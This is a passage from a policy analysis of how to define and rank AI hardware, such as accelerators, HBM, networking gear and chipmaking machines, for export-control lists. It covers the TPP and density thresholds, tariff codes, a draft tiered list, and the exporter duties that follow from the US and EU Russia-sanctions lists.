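MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of two is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise, so a count of operations that ignored bit length would favour the format with the fewest bits.

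Nvidia rates the H100, in the version for eight-chip servers, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so MacTOPS is half of it:

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. If two formats produce different scores, the higher one counts. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

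A reader could still get the score wrong from a datasheet. Nvidia's headline figure for 16-bit work on the H100 is also about 1,979 trillion operations per second, because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. The proclamation excludes this shortcut, so anyone who used the headline figure would double the score. The name H100 also covers a slower version on a plug-in card, which performs about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores roughly 12,100.

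Either version is far above 4,800, the main threshold in ECCN 3A090 under the October 2023 rules. A simple microcontroller that performs five million 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations a second scores 0.00008. The H100's score is about 200 million times higher, though both chips have the customs code 8542.31.

### Designing around a threshold

Any fixed threshold gives chip designers a target to stay under. The first American rule, in October 2022, also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia also made the H800, which had slower links too. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models, so the slower links evidently did not prevent serious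 AI work.

BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with relatively modern transistors counts towards the area.) The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres:

Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The new density measure covers chips that have been split up to stay below the TPP threshold. If a designer divided an H100 into four smaller chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the threshold of 4,800, and a buyer could still use the four together. But each chip would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, because area and performance would shrink in proportion. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 met the strictest definition if its density was 5.92 or more, so all four chips would have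 counted.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how closely a company can design a chip to such limits. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing capacity removed. It could perform about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. A lower category in the rules began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 was therefore just below the 2,400 TPP threshold and the 3.2 density threshold. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT adjusted its products to fall below the 2022 controls.

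The H20 also kept very fast memory, which TPP does not measure. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so a chip with a modest TPP can still be valuable. The 2026 tariff therefore uses a second parameter, total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a processor and its memory chips. One of the tariff's two ranges covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within this range. The H100 has practically the same TPP but falls outside it because its memory supplies only about 3,350 gigabytes per second. The second range covers AMD's MI325X, which the White House named along with the H200 as an example of what the tariff covers, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

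### Thresholds for memory and networking gear

HBM is the easiest of the three kinds of hardware to define. In December 2024, BIS set a bandwidth threshold of two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package or stack. A stack of HBM3, the generation in many H100s, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly seven per square millimetre. A GDDR6 chip, a common type of memory for graphics cards, delivers about 0.4. Because the gap is so wide, a manufacturer would struggle to make useful HBM that fell below the threshold. However, the threshold applies to HBM as a separate product. Once the stacks share a package with a processor, the usual test is whether the whole package meets the definition of an accelerator.

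Networking gear has no comparable measure. International control lists have long included an entry, 4A003.g in the American version, for equipment that combines the performance of several computers through links faster than two gigabytes per second. Nobody raised that threshold as the technology advanced, and a single port on a modern data-centre switch now runs at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. The entry also exempts network access controllers, a category that includes ordinary network adapters.

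Port speed is the obvious replacement. A data-centre switch with 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second can carry 25,600 gigabits per second in each direction, while an office switch with 48 one-gigabit ports carries 48. A threshold of 400 gigabits per second per port would exclude home and office switches, but it would not separate switches used in AI clusters from those used by cloud companies and large telecoms operators. It would also be fairly easy to avoid, because eight 100-gigabit ports carry as much as two 400-gigabit ports, though they need more cabling and are less efficient.

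A network's suitability for AI training depends on the bandwidth available to each accelerator. That bandwidth depends on the whole cluster, so an inspector cannot determine it from a single switch. Some products, however, have hardly any other purpose, such as the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting its accelerators directly. A list could name those products and, for other switches, use port speed only as a reason to ask what else the customer is buying.

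### Who can apply each description

Banks have the least information about the goods. McKinney (2023), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, found that few trade documents contain HS codes, and that bills of lading and invoices describe the same goods in many different ways. A bank that searched its documents for the official wording of 8542.31 would miss many shipments of processors. It also could not reliably convert between HS codes and ECCNs, because they often do not correspond one to one. HS codes are more useful for statistics. McKinney used them to identify Côte d'Ivoire as a new destination for American processors and controllers in 2022 and 2023, the kind of change that might indicate transshipment.

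Thresholds suit the manufacturer, which can calculate a chip's score once and pass it on to its distributors. A customs officer cannot tell a chip's TPP by looking at the box, but the American tariff avoids this problem by requiring the importer to declare whether the goods meet the thresholds. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, anyone importing goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 checks them against the thresholds. If the goods qualify, the importer adds the code 9903.79.01 and pays a 25 per cent duty, unless an exemption applies. If they do not, the importer adds 9903.79.02 and pays no extra duty. The test also covers anything that contains a qualifying chip, so a server with an H200 inside qualifies too.

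The Section 232 tariff's combination of customs codes and technical parameters is close to what an AI hardware list would need. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that the parameters come from US export control rules, so definitions written for export licensing already work on an ordinary import form. The tariff's three codes include 8473.30, which the CHPL lacks, but leave out bare chips. Customs officers get a yes or no answer, and they can pursue a false answer as an offence without first proving where the goods were going. However, the tariff applies only to imports into the United States, and a list meant to stop diversion would need the same question on export forms.

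A dishonest trader can answer no. For some chip sales to China, BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before export, as Pillsbury explains. Even a test may not be enough, because if a limit exists only in software, someone can remove it after the goods have crossed the border. The mining boards in *Atlas Power* ran more slowly than the buyer expected when they arrived, so Nvidia supplied new firmware, the software built into the board, and the buyer installed it to raise their speed. The tariff's definition partly deals with this problem by using a chip's theoretical maximum, which is assumed to be the highest figure its manufacturer has published.

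Part numbers require no calculation. A warehouse worker can read one on a label, and a bank can search for one on an invoice. A plug-in H100 card, for example, has the Nvidia number 900-21010-0000-000. But a single accelerator may have several numbers. The processor on Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining board has its own number, GA-100-105F-A1, and server companies often resell Nvidia's boards under numbers of their own. A complete list would be long and would need additions with every new product. Smugglers could also print new labels, which is far easier than redesigning a chip.

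There is also a legal reason to be cautious about part numbers. When the US Trade Representative considered exempting products from tariffs on Chinese goods, it refused requests that defined a product by its maker or trade name and asked for physical characteristics instead. An exemption then applied to like products from any importer. An AI agreement would need the same neutrality, because a list of Nvidia and AMD part numbers would leave out an equally powerful chip from Huawei.

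| | HS code | Technical threshold | Part number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the border | On the declaration | Needs a datasheet or a yes-or-no statement | On the label, if someone opens the box |
| At a bank | Often missing from the documents | Rarely possible | Searchable if the invoice shows it |
| At a sales desk | Known for each product | Available from the manufacturer | On every order |
| Breadth | Whole families of goods | Any maker's product above a set level | One product |
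| Main way round it | Declare a neighbouring code | Redesign the chip to fall just below | Relabel the goods |
| Ageing | Slow, with revisions years apart | Faster, as chips improve and designers adapt | With each new product |

### A sample entry

An entry for accelerators could use a customs code to select shipments, a technical threshold to define the item, and part numbers to help people recognize it faster.

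| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Accelerator, as a bare chip, on a board or in a server |
| Customs codes | 8542.31, 8473.30, 8471.50, 8471.80 |
| Threshold | Contains a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| Known products | Nvidia H100 (plug-in card 900-21010-0000-000), Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X, and servers that contain them. Examples only |
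| Exporter's statement | Whether the goods meet the threshold, with the chip's TPP and the maker's part number |

The threshold would have to take precedence over the examples, so that a chip that met it was on the list even if it wasn't named. The numbers here come from the October 2023 US rules, and an agreement could choose others. HBM would get a similar entry under 8542.32, with bandwidth per square millimetre in place of TPP. The entry for networking gear, under 8517.62, would have to rely mainly on named products.

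Suppose a crate arrives at an airport declared as "computer parts" under code 8473.30, with a statement that nothing inside meets the threshold. If the officer opens it and finds a card with the H100's part number, the officer can hold the shipment without calculating anything. If the part number is unfamiliar, the officer can ask for the datasheet and multiply two figures to check the card against the threshold. If someone has replaced the label, the officer needs an expert or a way to read the serial number from the card itself.

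Servers are harder to check, because the number on the outside is the server maker's, and many models are available both with and without accelerators. The officer would have to open the case or ask the maker what it installed in that machine.

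## Ranking AI hardware into tiers

Airports don't have enough officers to open every server that passes through. The upper tiers of the CHPL are meant to show which listed goods deserve attention first. Governments could rank AI hardware by the same criteria, but some of the rankings would be awkward.

### The three tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) places goods in Tier 1 if they are critical to Russia's precision-guided weapons, Russia does not produce them, and few manufacturers anywhere do. The first condition keeps officers from spending time on goods that are not critical. The second excludes goods that the target makes at home, which customs officers cannot stop because the goods never cross a border. The third means that governments can reach nearly the whole supply by dealing with a few companies.

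The next tiers down have looser conditions on domestic production and the number of manufacturers. BIS does not say how many manufacturers count as "limited".

The test of home production requires a target, and an AI agreement might not have one, because any party could cheat. The ranking below uses China as an example target, since American chip controls already target it and researchers have published detailed estimates of what it can make. However, China might be a leading member of the agreement, as it is in the draft by Scher and his colleagues.

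### Accelerators and servers

Accelerators are critical by definition, because they do the calculations. Few companies design them. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC, which has almost 90 per cent of leading-edge chipmaking capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

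China's domestic production is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million or so. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half the H100's rate, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. A list with a threshold of 4,800 would therefore cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

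The figure of 880,000 includes many chips with foreign memory. In March, IFP estimated that a new US rule could let American companies sell China up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s, which would be about four times what China could make in 2026. An H200 has practically the same TPP as an H100, so the estimate implies Chinese production equivalent to only about 250,000 H100s.

Other Chinese designers add some chips to Huawei's total. Cambricon aims to produce 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, but it will reach that goal only if its foundry has the capacity and enough of the chips work. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to dominate at home. That may well be right, but Chinese companies could supply most of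 the domestic market while it remains badly short of chips.

Accelerators belong in Tier 1 because China cannot yet make enough chips of the necessary quality. Whether the target can do so is a more sensible test than a literal reading of BIS's definitions. Read literally, they would put accelerators in Tier 2, because China has some production of its own and its AI companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The four governments did not read the definitions literally for Russia either. They put integrated circuits at the top of the CHPL even though Russian factories make simple chips, some of which investigators have found in missiles.

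Complete servers do badly on two of the tests, because many companies assemble them, including several in China. The CHPL lists their customs code in Tier 3.A. Such a low tier would be a mistake for AI hardware, because an officer would then give a crate with eight accelerators a lower priority than a crate with one. A server or rack should therefore have the same tier as its most sensitive part. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs, each more powerful than an H100, so one diverted rack would exceed four times the limit of 16 H100s in Scher's draft.

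### High-bandwidth memory

HBM passes all three tests more clearly than accelerators do. Leading accelerators depend on it, and three companies dominate the supply. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 per cent for Samsung and 18 per cent for Micron. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

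China has only begun to make its own HBM. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, would start limited production of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, so it has to make two to three times as many chips to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM of its own from an unnamed source.

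Epoch AI gives a somewhat higher estimate, that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the news reports unless much of the memory is of an older generation, so the true number may be lower. Either way, this supply is a small part of what Chinese chip designers want. They have been looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Reuters reported that four of them had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive.

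The test of home production has a different result if the item is memory in general. CXMT earned 10 per cent of the world's revenue from conventional DRAM in the same quarter. The CHPL's customs code covers both conventional memory and HBM, so anyone applying the test to that code would conclude that China makes plenty. Governments would have to define the items precisely before ranking them.

### Networking gear, power and cooling

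Networking gear is critical for large clusters but not for small ones. Sixteen accelerators in two servers need only a few cables between them, while ten thousand need a large and expensive network.

China does well in networking. Epoch AI considers large systems and networking to be arguably Huawei's most competitive area. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 accelerators into one network in which any chip can communicate with any other at full speed. A larger system, due at the end of 2026, will connect 8,192, but distant chips will have to share links. This may slow them down, and Huawei has not published measurements showing by how much. Still, a company that can build such systems does not badly need smuggled switches. Chinese companies are also among the largest makers of optical transceivers, the modules that send data between racks as light.

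The CHPL's tests also leave out how many ordinary buyers an item has. BIS notes that the goods in Tiers 1 and 2 have "extensive commercial applications" and ranks them first anyway. This works because sending any of them to Russia is illegal, whatever the buyer wants them for. Most buyers of fast switches are telephone companies and cloud providers that the parties to an AI agreement would not want to obstruct, so an AI hardware list needs a fourth test that measures an item's ordinary demand.

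NVLink switches pass that test, unlike ordinary fast switches. In a current rack, NVLink lets each GPU send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, compared with about 100 over the ordinary network outside the rack. Checking every shipment of NVLink switches would inconvenience hardly anyone, while checking every fast Ethernet switch would burden the whole telecoms industry.

Power and cooling equipment fails nearly every test. Clusters need it, but so do hospitals and steelworks, and factories in many countries, including China, make it. It is also of little use for detecting small clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, or perhaps 20 with the rest of their servers, which is less than a typical fast charger for electric cars. A site with 100,000 H100s would need at least 70 megawatts for the chips alone, but an inspector could learn about it more easily from the electricity company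 than from customs declarations for transformers.

### Packaging and chipmaking equipment

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its HBM stacks on a thin base with very dense wiring. Its supply is extremely concentrated. According to IFP, almost all leading American AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, and Nvidia alone has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026. But packaging is a service that TSMC performs in its own factories. Only the finished accelerator is shipped to a customer, so customs officers have no separate packaging item to look for.

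A list could instead cover the goods that go into the process. One is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, before memory is attached. An earlier IFP analysis reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies. A bare die is useless to most buyers but valuable to a company that can package it, and it should be in the same tier as a finished accelerator. The list could also include the machines that bond dies together. IFP notes that Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the bonding machines that SK Hynix uses for HBM.

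These machines belong with the rest of the chipmaking equipment. The most important piece of that equipment is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes it, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Without them, China's leading foundry, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does.

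By the three tests, chipmaking machines belong in Tier 1, yet the CHPL puts them in Tier 4.A. One possible reason is that Russia has no advanced chip industry, so a lithography machine would be of little use to it for years. SMIC could use one much sooner. The value of equipment depends on what the buyer already has, and a ranking by item can reflect that only if it is written for a particular buyer.

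### A draft list

The table below is a worked example, not any government's policy. It assumes an agreement to stop a state from importing computing power it cannot produce itself, an aim similar to that of the Russia sanctions. Officers would check Tier 1 goods whenever they came across them. They would check Tier 2 goods if there were any other warning sign, such as a newly founded buyer, and Tier 3 goods only if the quantity was unusual or the buyer had also ordered something from a higher tier.

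| Item | Tier | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks that are not yet part of an accelerator | 1 | Three companies make nearly all of them, and a shortage holds back Chinese accelerator production | Chinese production is growing, and some chips can use ordinary memory |
| Accelerators, as bare chips or on boards, and unpackaged logic dies | 1 | They do the computing, and TSMC makes most of them | Huawei makes over a million a year |
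| Servers and racks that contain accelerators | 1 | They are ready to use, and one rack can exceed a cluster limit | They look like ordinary servers from outside |
| Switches built only to connect accelerators | 2 | They have few other uses | Huawei makes its own |
| Machines for advanced chipmaking, HBM production and packaging | 2 | Very few companies make them, and each one produces chips for years | They add nothing to the number of chips in use today |
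| Other fast switches, adapters and optical links | 3 | Large clusters need thousands of them | Most buyers have nothing to do with AI training |
| Power and cooling equipment | Not listed | Too many makers and too many ordinary uses | Very large orders could still reveal an undeclared site |

The three tests alone would put chipmaking machines in Tier 1, but they are in Tier 2 here because of what the tiers mean in practice. A lithography machine fills several freight containers and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it, so random checks at airports are the wrong way to look for one. ASML's records would be more useful. The smaller bonding machines are easier to hide and might belong in a higher tier.

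### Does memory come before finished chips?

HBM is at the top of the table because it currently limits how many accelerators China can make. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 output by memory source.

| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
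| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore accounts for about a third of the total, and two-thirds of the chips that use any HBM. Most of it comes from the stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese production and smuggling, so each stack customs officers seize will matter more than it did in 2025.

The case is weaker if one compares a single smuggled chip with the memory inside it. An H200 contains six HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that China's stockpile of just over ten million stacks was enough for one to two million of Huawei's accelerators, or roughly five to ten stacks each. Six loose stacks would therefore give Huawei the memory for about one accelerator, with perhaps half the computing power of an H100. A smuggled H200 is a greater loss than six loose stacks because it comes with the same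 number of stacks and a much better processor.

Loose HBM is easier to overlook, however. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price, the 96 gigabytes in one version of Huawei's chip would cost $1,440. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200. An officer who selects shipments by value per item would notice the H200 long before the memory. This is a reason to name HBM explicitly and keep it in the same tier as accelerators.

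Ranking loose HBM well above packaged HBM would also create a loophole. The first American controls on HBM did not cover the stacks inside Nvidia's H20 chips, and Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s by the time of the earlier IFP analysis.

News of the planned HBM controls leaked almost six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply. The CHPL did not carry this risk because exports of the listed goods to Russia were already illegal when the list appeared. Governments that published an AI hardware list before restricting the listed goods would show buyers what to stockpile.

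The largest doubt about HBM is that Huawei can design around it. Half of the accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate use ordinary memory, probably the low-power type found in phones. They can move 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. The lower speed matters less for processing a prompt, the task Huawei designed the chip for, than for generating the answer, because processing a prompt takes more calculation for each piece of data. No list could usefully include phone memory, so stricter checks on HBM would reduce the quality of China's accelerators more than their number.

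Memory may also stop being the main constraint. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times, because its processors are improving faster. Huawei would then lack good processors more than memory, so logic dies and lithography machines should rank first. These are projections, and CXMT's production problems could easily delay the change. But if an AI hardware list went as long without a review as the CHPL has, its priorities could end up reversed.

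### How the aim changes the order

The draft list's order suits a ban on transfers to a single state, and other kinds of agreement would need a different order. The right order also depends on which state is banned. Loose HBM is valuable to China because Chinese companies can package it. A country without a chip industry could not use it and would want complete servers, so servers should come first on a list for that country. NVLink switches would also move up, since the country would have no domestic supplier like Huawei to provide alternatives.

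Suppose instead that the agreement caps the size of training clusters for everyone. Owners may keep accelerators but may not gather too many in one place without declaring them. Servers and racks would rank first, followed by loose accelerators and the switches that connect them. Ordinary fast switches would matter more, because a large order of them is one of the few signs that distinguish a big cluster from many small ones. HBM would matter less, and chipmaking machines even less, unless a party had an undeclared factory.

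A border list would miss much of the problem in this case, because the chips for a forbidden cluster could come from data centres in the same country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that the large American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. A company that already owns hundreds of thousands of accelerators does not need to smuggle any, so only inspections could show whether it was keeping to the cap.

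A halt to new chip production would almost reverse the order of the list. Machines for lithography, HBM production and packaging would come first, followed by HBM stacks and logic dies, which would be evidence that a factory was still running. Finished accelerators would matter mainly if they were new. An officer might learn when a chip was made from the production date on its markings, as investigators do with missile parts.

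Equipment controls have no effect on existing chips, but this matters less while the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, if production had stopped a year ago, the world would have about 30 per cent of its present computing power. The effect would not be immediate if factories finished the chips they had begun, since Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes about five months to make.

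| Aim of the agreement | Check first | Check last |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfers to China | HBM, accelerators, servers with accelerators | Ordinary networking gear |
| Ban on transfers to a state without a chip industry | Servers with accelerators, then the switches that connect them | HBM, logic dies |
| Cap on large training clusters | Servers and racks, accelerators, switches | Chipmaking machines |
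| Halt to new chip production | Chipmaking and packaging machines, HBM, logic dies | Networking gear, older accelerators |

Servers and loose accelerators rank near the top in three of the four cases, so they would be the safest items to start with if governments wanted to begin a list before settling the terms of an agreement.

### A short list or a long one

BIS gives priority to the nine CHPL codes in Tiers 1 and 2, which fall under the most comprehensive American controls, including controls on some goods made outside the United States. The European Commission uses the same tiers in its version of the list but does not single out those nine codes.

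The argument for a short list is that attention is limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customs office can open 100 shipments a week, and that a short list matches 200 a week, of which ten are illegal. If officers choose at random among the matches, they find five illegal shipments on average. If the office adds ordinary networking gear and other common goods, the list matches 2,000 shipments, of which 14 are illegal. The officers can then open only one in twenty, so they find 0.7 on average, even though the longer list covers more of the smuggling.

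Tiers avoid most of this loss. The office could use 90 of its inspections on the original 200 shipments and find 4.5 illegal ones on average. The other ten inspections would go to the remaining 1,800 shipments and almost never find anything, but over several years they would show whether smugglers had moved to goods in the lower tiers. Real officers would do better than this, because they can also consider the buyer, the route and the price.

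Smugglers can read a short list and ship what it leaves out. If it covered only finished accelerators, they could send dies and memory separately to a country with a packaging plant. The CHPL's nine codes are harder to evade this way because they are so broad, whereas an AI hardware list with technical thresholds would leave more room for substitutes that fall just outside it.

For AI hardware, the choice may matter less than it did for Russia. The CHPL has 50 items, nine of them in the group that BIS singles out. The draft has only six, three of them in the top tier, so a bank clerk could learn the whole list in an afternoon. The ordinary switches, adapters and optical links in Tier 3 lengthen the list and probably account for more shipments than all the other items together. Governments could leave these out at first and add them if investigators found that smugglers were supplying large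 clusters with them. Governments should include HBM and logic dies from the beginning, even though few officers will see them, because the few companies that make them can check their own customers.

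## What listing obliges exporters, banks and transit states to do

The CHPL itself created no duties, but the EU has since attached binding ones to the listed codes. The United States has mostly issued advice, though a company that ignores it takes a legal risk.

| Measure | Who it concerns | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for goods made abroad with American technology | Anyone who ships them to Russia | Binding | 2022, widened since |
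| US customer certification for Tiers 1 and 2 | Exporters | Advice | October 2023 |
| US screening against a public list of past shippers to Russia | Exporters | Advice | July 2024 |
| EU contract clause against re-export to Russia (Article 12g) | EU exporters | Binding | March 2024 |
| EU documented risk assessment (Article 12gb) | EU exporters and the foreign companies they control | Binding | December 2024 |
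| EU ban on selling two listed codes to Kyrgyzstan (Article 12f) | EU exporters | Binding | April 2026 |
| US reports of suspicious payments | Banks in the United States | Reporting is binding, watching for the codes is advice | May 2023 for the codes |
| US secondary sanctions | Banks outside the United States | A threat, not a duty | December 2023 |

As with the CHPL, governments could publish an AI hardware list quickly, but each would have to change its own law before anyone had to act on it.

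### Exporters under American rules

An American exporter needs a licence to send any listed good to Russia, and BIS refuses most applications. A company elsewhere may need the same licence, because American export rules apply to goods made in the United States wherever they go. For shipments to Russia, the foreign direct product rule also covers many Tier 1 and Tier 2 goods made abroad with American technology, software or production equipment. For example, a microcontroller made in Taiwan on American machines can need an American licence to be shipped from Dubai to Moscow, even if it has never been in the United States.

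A trader in Dubai may not know or care about this rule. BIS can respond by putting the trader on its Entity List, which cuts a company off from American goods. BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) counted more than 200 companies outside Russia that BIS had listed for passing goods on to Russia. The communique also warned that shipping CHPL goods to Russia, or providing banking or transport to those who ship them, "requires authorization". This overstates the law, because a Chinese company that sells Russia a capacitor made entirely with Chinese technology needs no American or European licence. However, the United States can still sanction the company.

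Most of what BIS tells exporters about the CHPL is advice. For BIS's *Exporting Commercial Goods*, a guide that the United States published with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the five governments reviewed export data for the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2. They became suspicious of importers that had received no exports before the invasion, importers that had bought other goods but none under the nine codes, and importers whose purchases under those codes rose sharply after the invasion. The governments urge exporters to ask when a new customer was founded and whether its business fits the order, and suggest looking up the address, which may be someone's home. Other warning signs include a buyer who pays far above the market price, and a series of small payments from one account to several suppliers of similar goods.

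In October 2023, BIS recommended that exporters of goods under the nine codes ask customers outside the sanctions coalition to certify in writing that they will not send the goods on to Russia. Smugglers will sign anyway, but prosecutors can then use the false statement. The certification may also inform honest distributors that American rules still apply to goods they have in stock.

In July 2024, BIS advised exporters of CHPL goods to check the parties to a sale against the Trade Integrity Project, a public database of companies outside Russia that had shipped CHPL goods there since 2023. The Open Source Centre, a British research organisation, identified the companies from trade records. A match does not prove a crime, because the shipment may have been legal in the company's own country. A new front company will not appear until one of its shipments has been recorded. Checking addresses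 as well as names helps a little, since front companies often share an office. BIS had added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List in June 2024 for this reason.

BIS cannot fine an exporter merely for skipping these checks. But American export rules treat people as knowing something if they were aware of a high probability that it was true, and deliberately avoiding the evidence does not protect them. An exporter that sold microcontrollers to a company in the database without asking questions would therefore struggle to argue that it did not know where they were going. BIS can also write to an exporter about a particular customer, either in a "red flag" letter, which warns the exporter but lets it decide what to do, or in an "is informed" letter, which makes a licence compulsory.

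### The EU's contract clause

European exporters were in a similar position until the end of 2023. In April 2022 the Commission had advised them to have buyers promise not to resell goods to Russia, and many did. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade with Russia, now requires EU exporters to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts when they sell CHPL goods, aviation goods, jet fuel or firearms to buyers in most countries outside the EU.

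According to the European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), contracts signed on or after 19 December 2023 have needed the clause since 20 March 2024, and companies had until the end of 2024 to amend older contracts that were still running. The duty does not apply to sales to 11 partner countries, including the United States, Japan, the UK, South Korea and Switzerland. Taiwan belongs to the wider coalition that controls exports to Russia but is not one of the 11, so a German company that sells listed chips to a buyer in Taipei needs the clause in the contract.

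An exporter may also leave the clause out of a contract with a foreign public authority or an international organisation, but must tell its own government about the contract. According to the text of the article in Better Regulation's legal database (*Article 12g*, 2024), contracts for the five machine-tool codes in Tier 4.B are exempt too. This second exemption is odd, because a diverted machine tool stays useful for a long time.

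The Commission offers a model clause but lets companies write their own. In the model, the buyer agrees not to send the goods to Russia, to use its best efforts to stop later buyers from doing so, and to set up a system to monitor them. The buyer must also answer the exporter's questions about compliance within two weeks. If the buyer breaks any of these promises, the exporter may end the contract and claim a penalty, set as a percentage that the Commission leaves blank. The law requires "adequate remedies" without setting a minimum, although the Commission says they should be strong enough to deter breaches.

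An exporter that learns of a breach must report it to its government. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024), authorities could take action against an exporter that omits the clause, provides weak remedies or does not report a suspected breach. The firm expects the risk of enforcement to vary between member states.

The clause binds only the buyer who signs it. If a distributor in Istanbul sells to a second trader, and the second trader sells to Russia, the exporter has no contract with the company that sold to Russia. In April 2026 the EU closed this gap for oil tankers. When an EU owner sells a tanker, the buyer must now promise to put the same ban in any resale contract and to require the next buyer to do the same. The EU did not extend this requirement to CHPL goods. The requirement would probably be much harder to apply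 to microcontrollers, which a distributor may resell in hundreds of small lots, than to ships with registration numbers. Accelerators fall between the two, since they have serial numbers but sell in large quantities.

The 2026 sanctions packages made the clause easier to enforce. An exporter that stops deliveries to a suspicious distributor may face a lawsuit in the distributor's country. The April package extended a ban on paying such claims to cover companies in most non-EU countries if they supply banned goods to Russia. In July, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) let European companies go to EU courts to recover their losses from these lawsuits.

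### The EU's risk assessment

Since 26 December 2024, Article 12gb has required exporters of CHPL goods to identify and assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia, keep the assessment up to date in writing, and adopt policies and controls to manage the risk. Companies that sell these goods only within the EU or to the partner countries are exempt. Better Regulation's *Article 8ga* (2024) contains a matching duty for Belarus that took effect a week later.

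A European company must also make sure that any company it owns or controls outside the EU carries out the same checks when selling CHPL goods. It is excused if it cannot control that company for reasons it did not cause, such as a local law. Many electronics companies sell through subsidiaries in Asia, so the article would be much easier to avoid if it applied only to the European head office.

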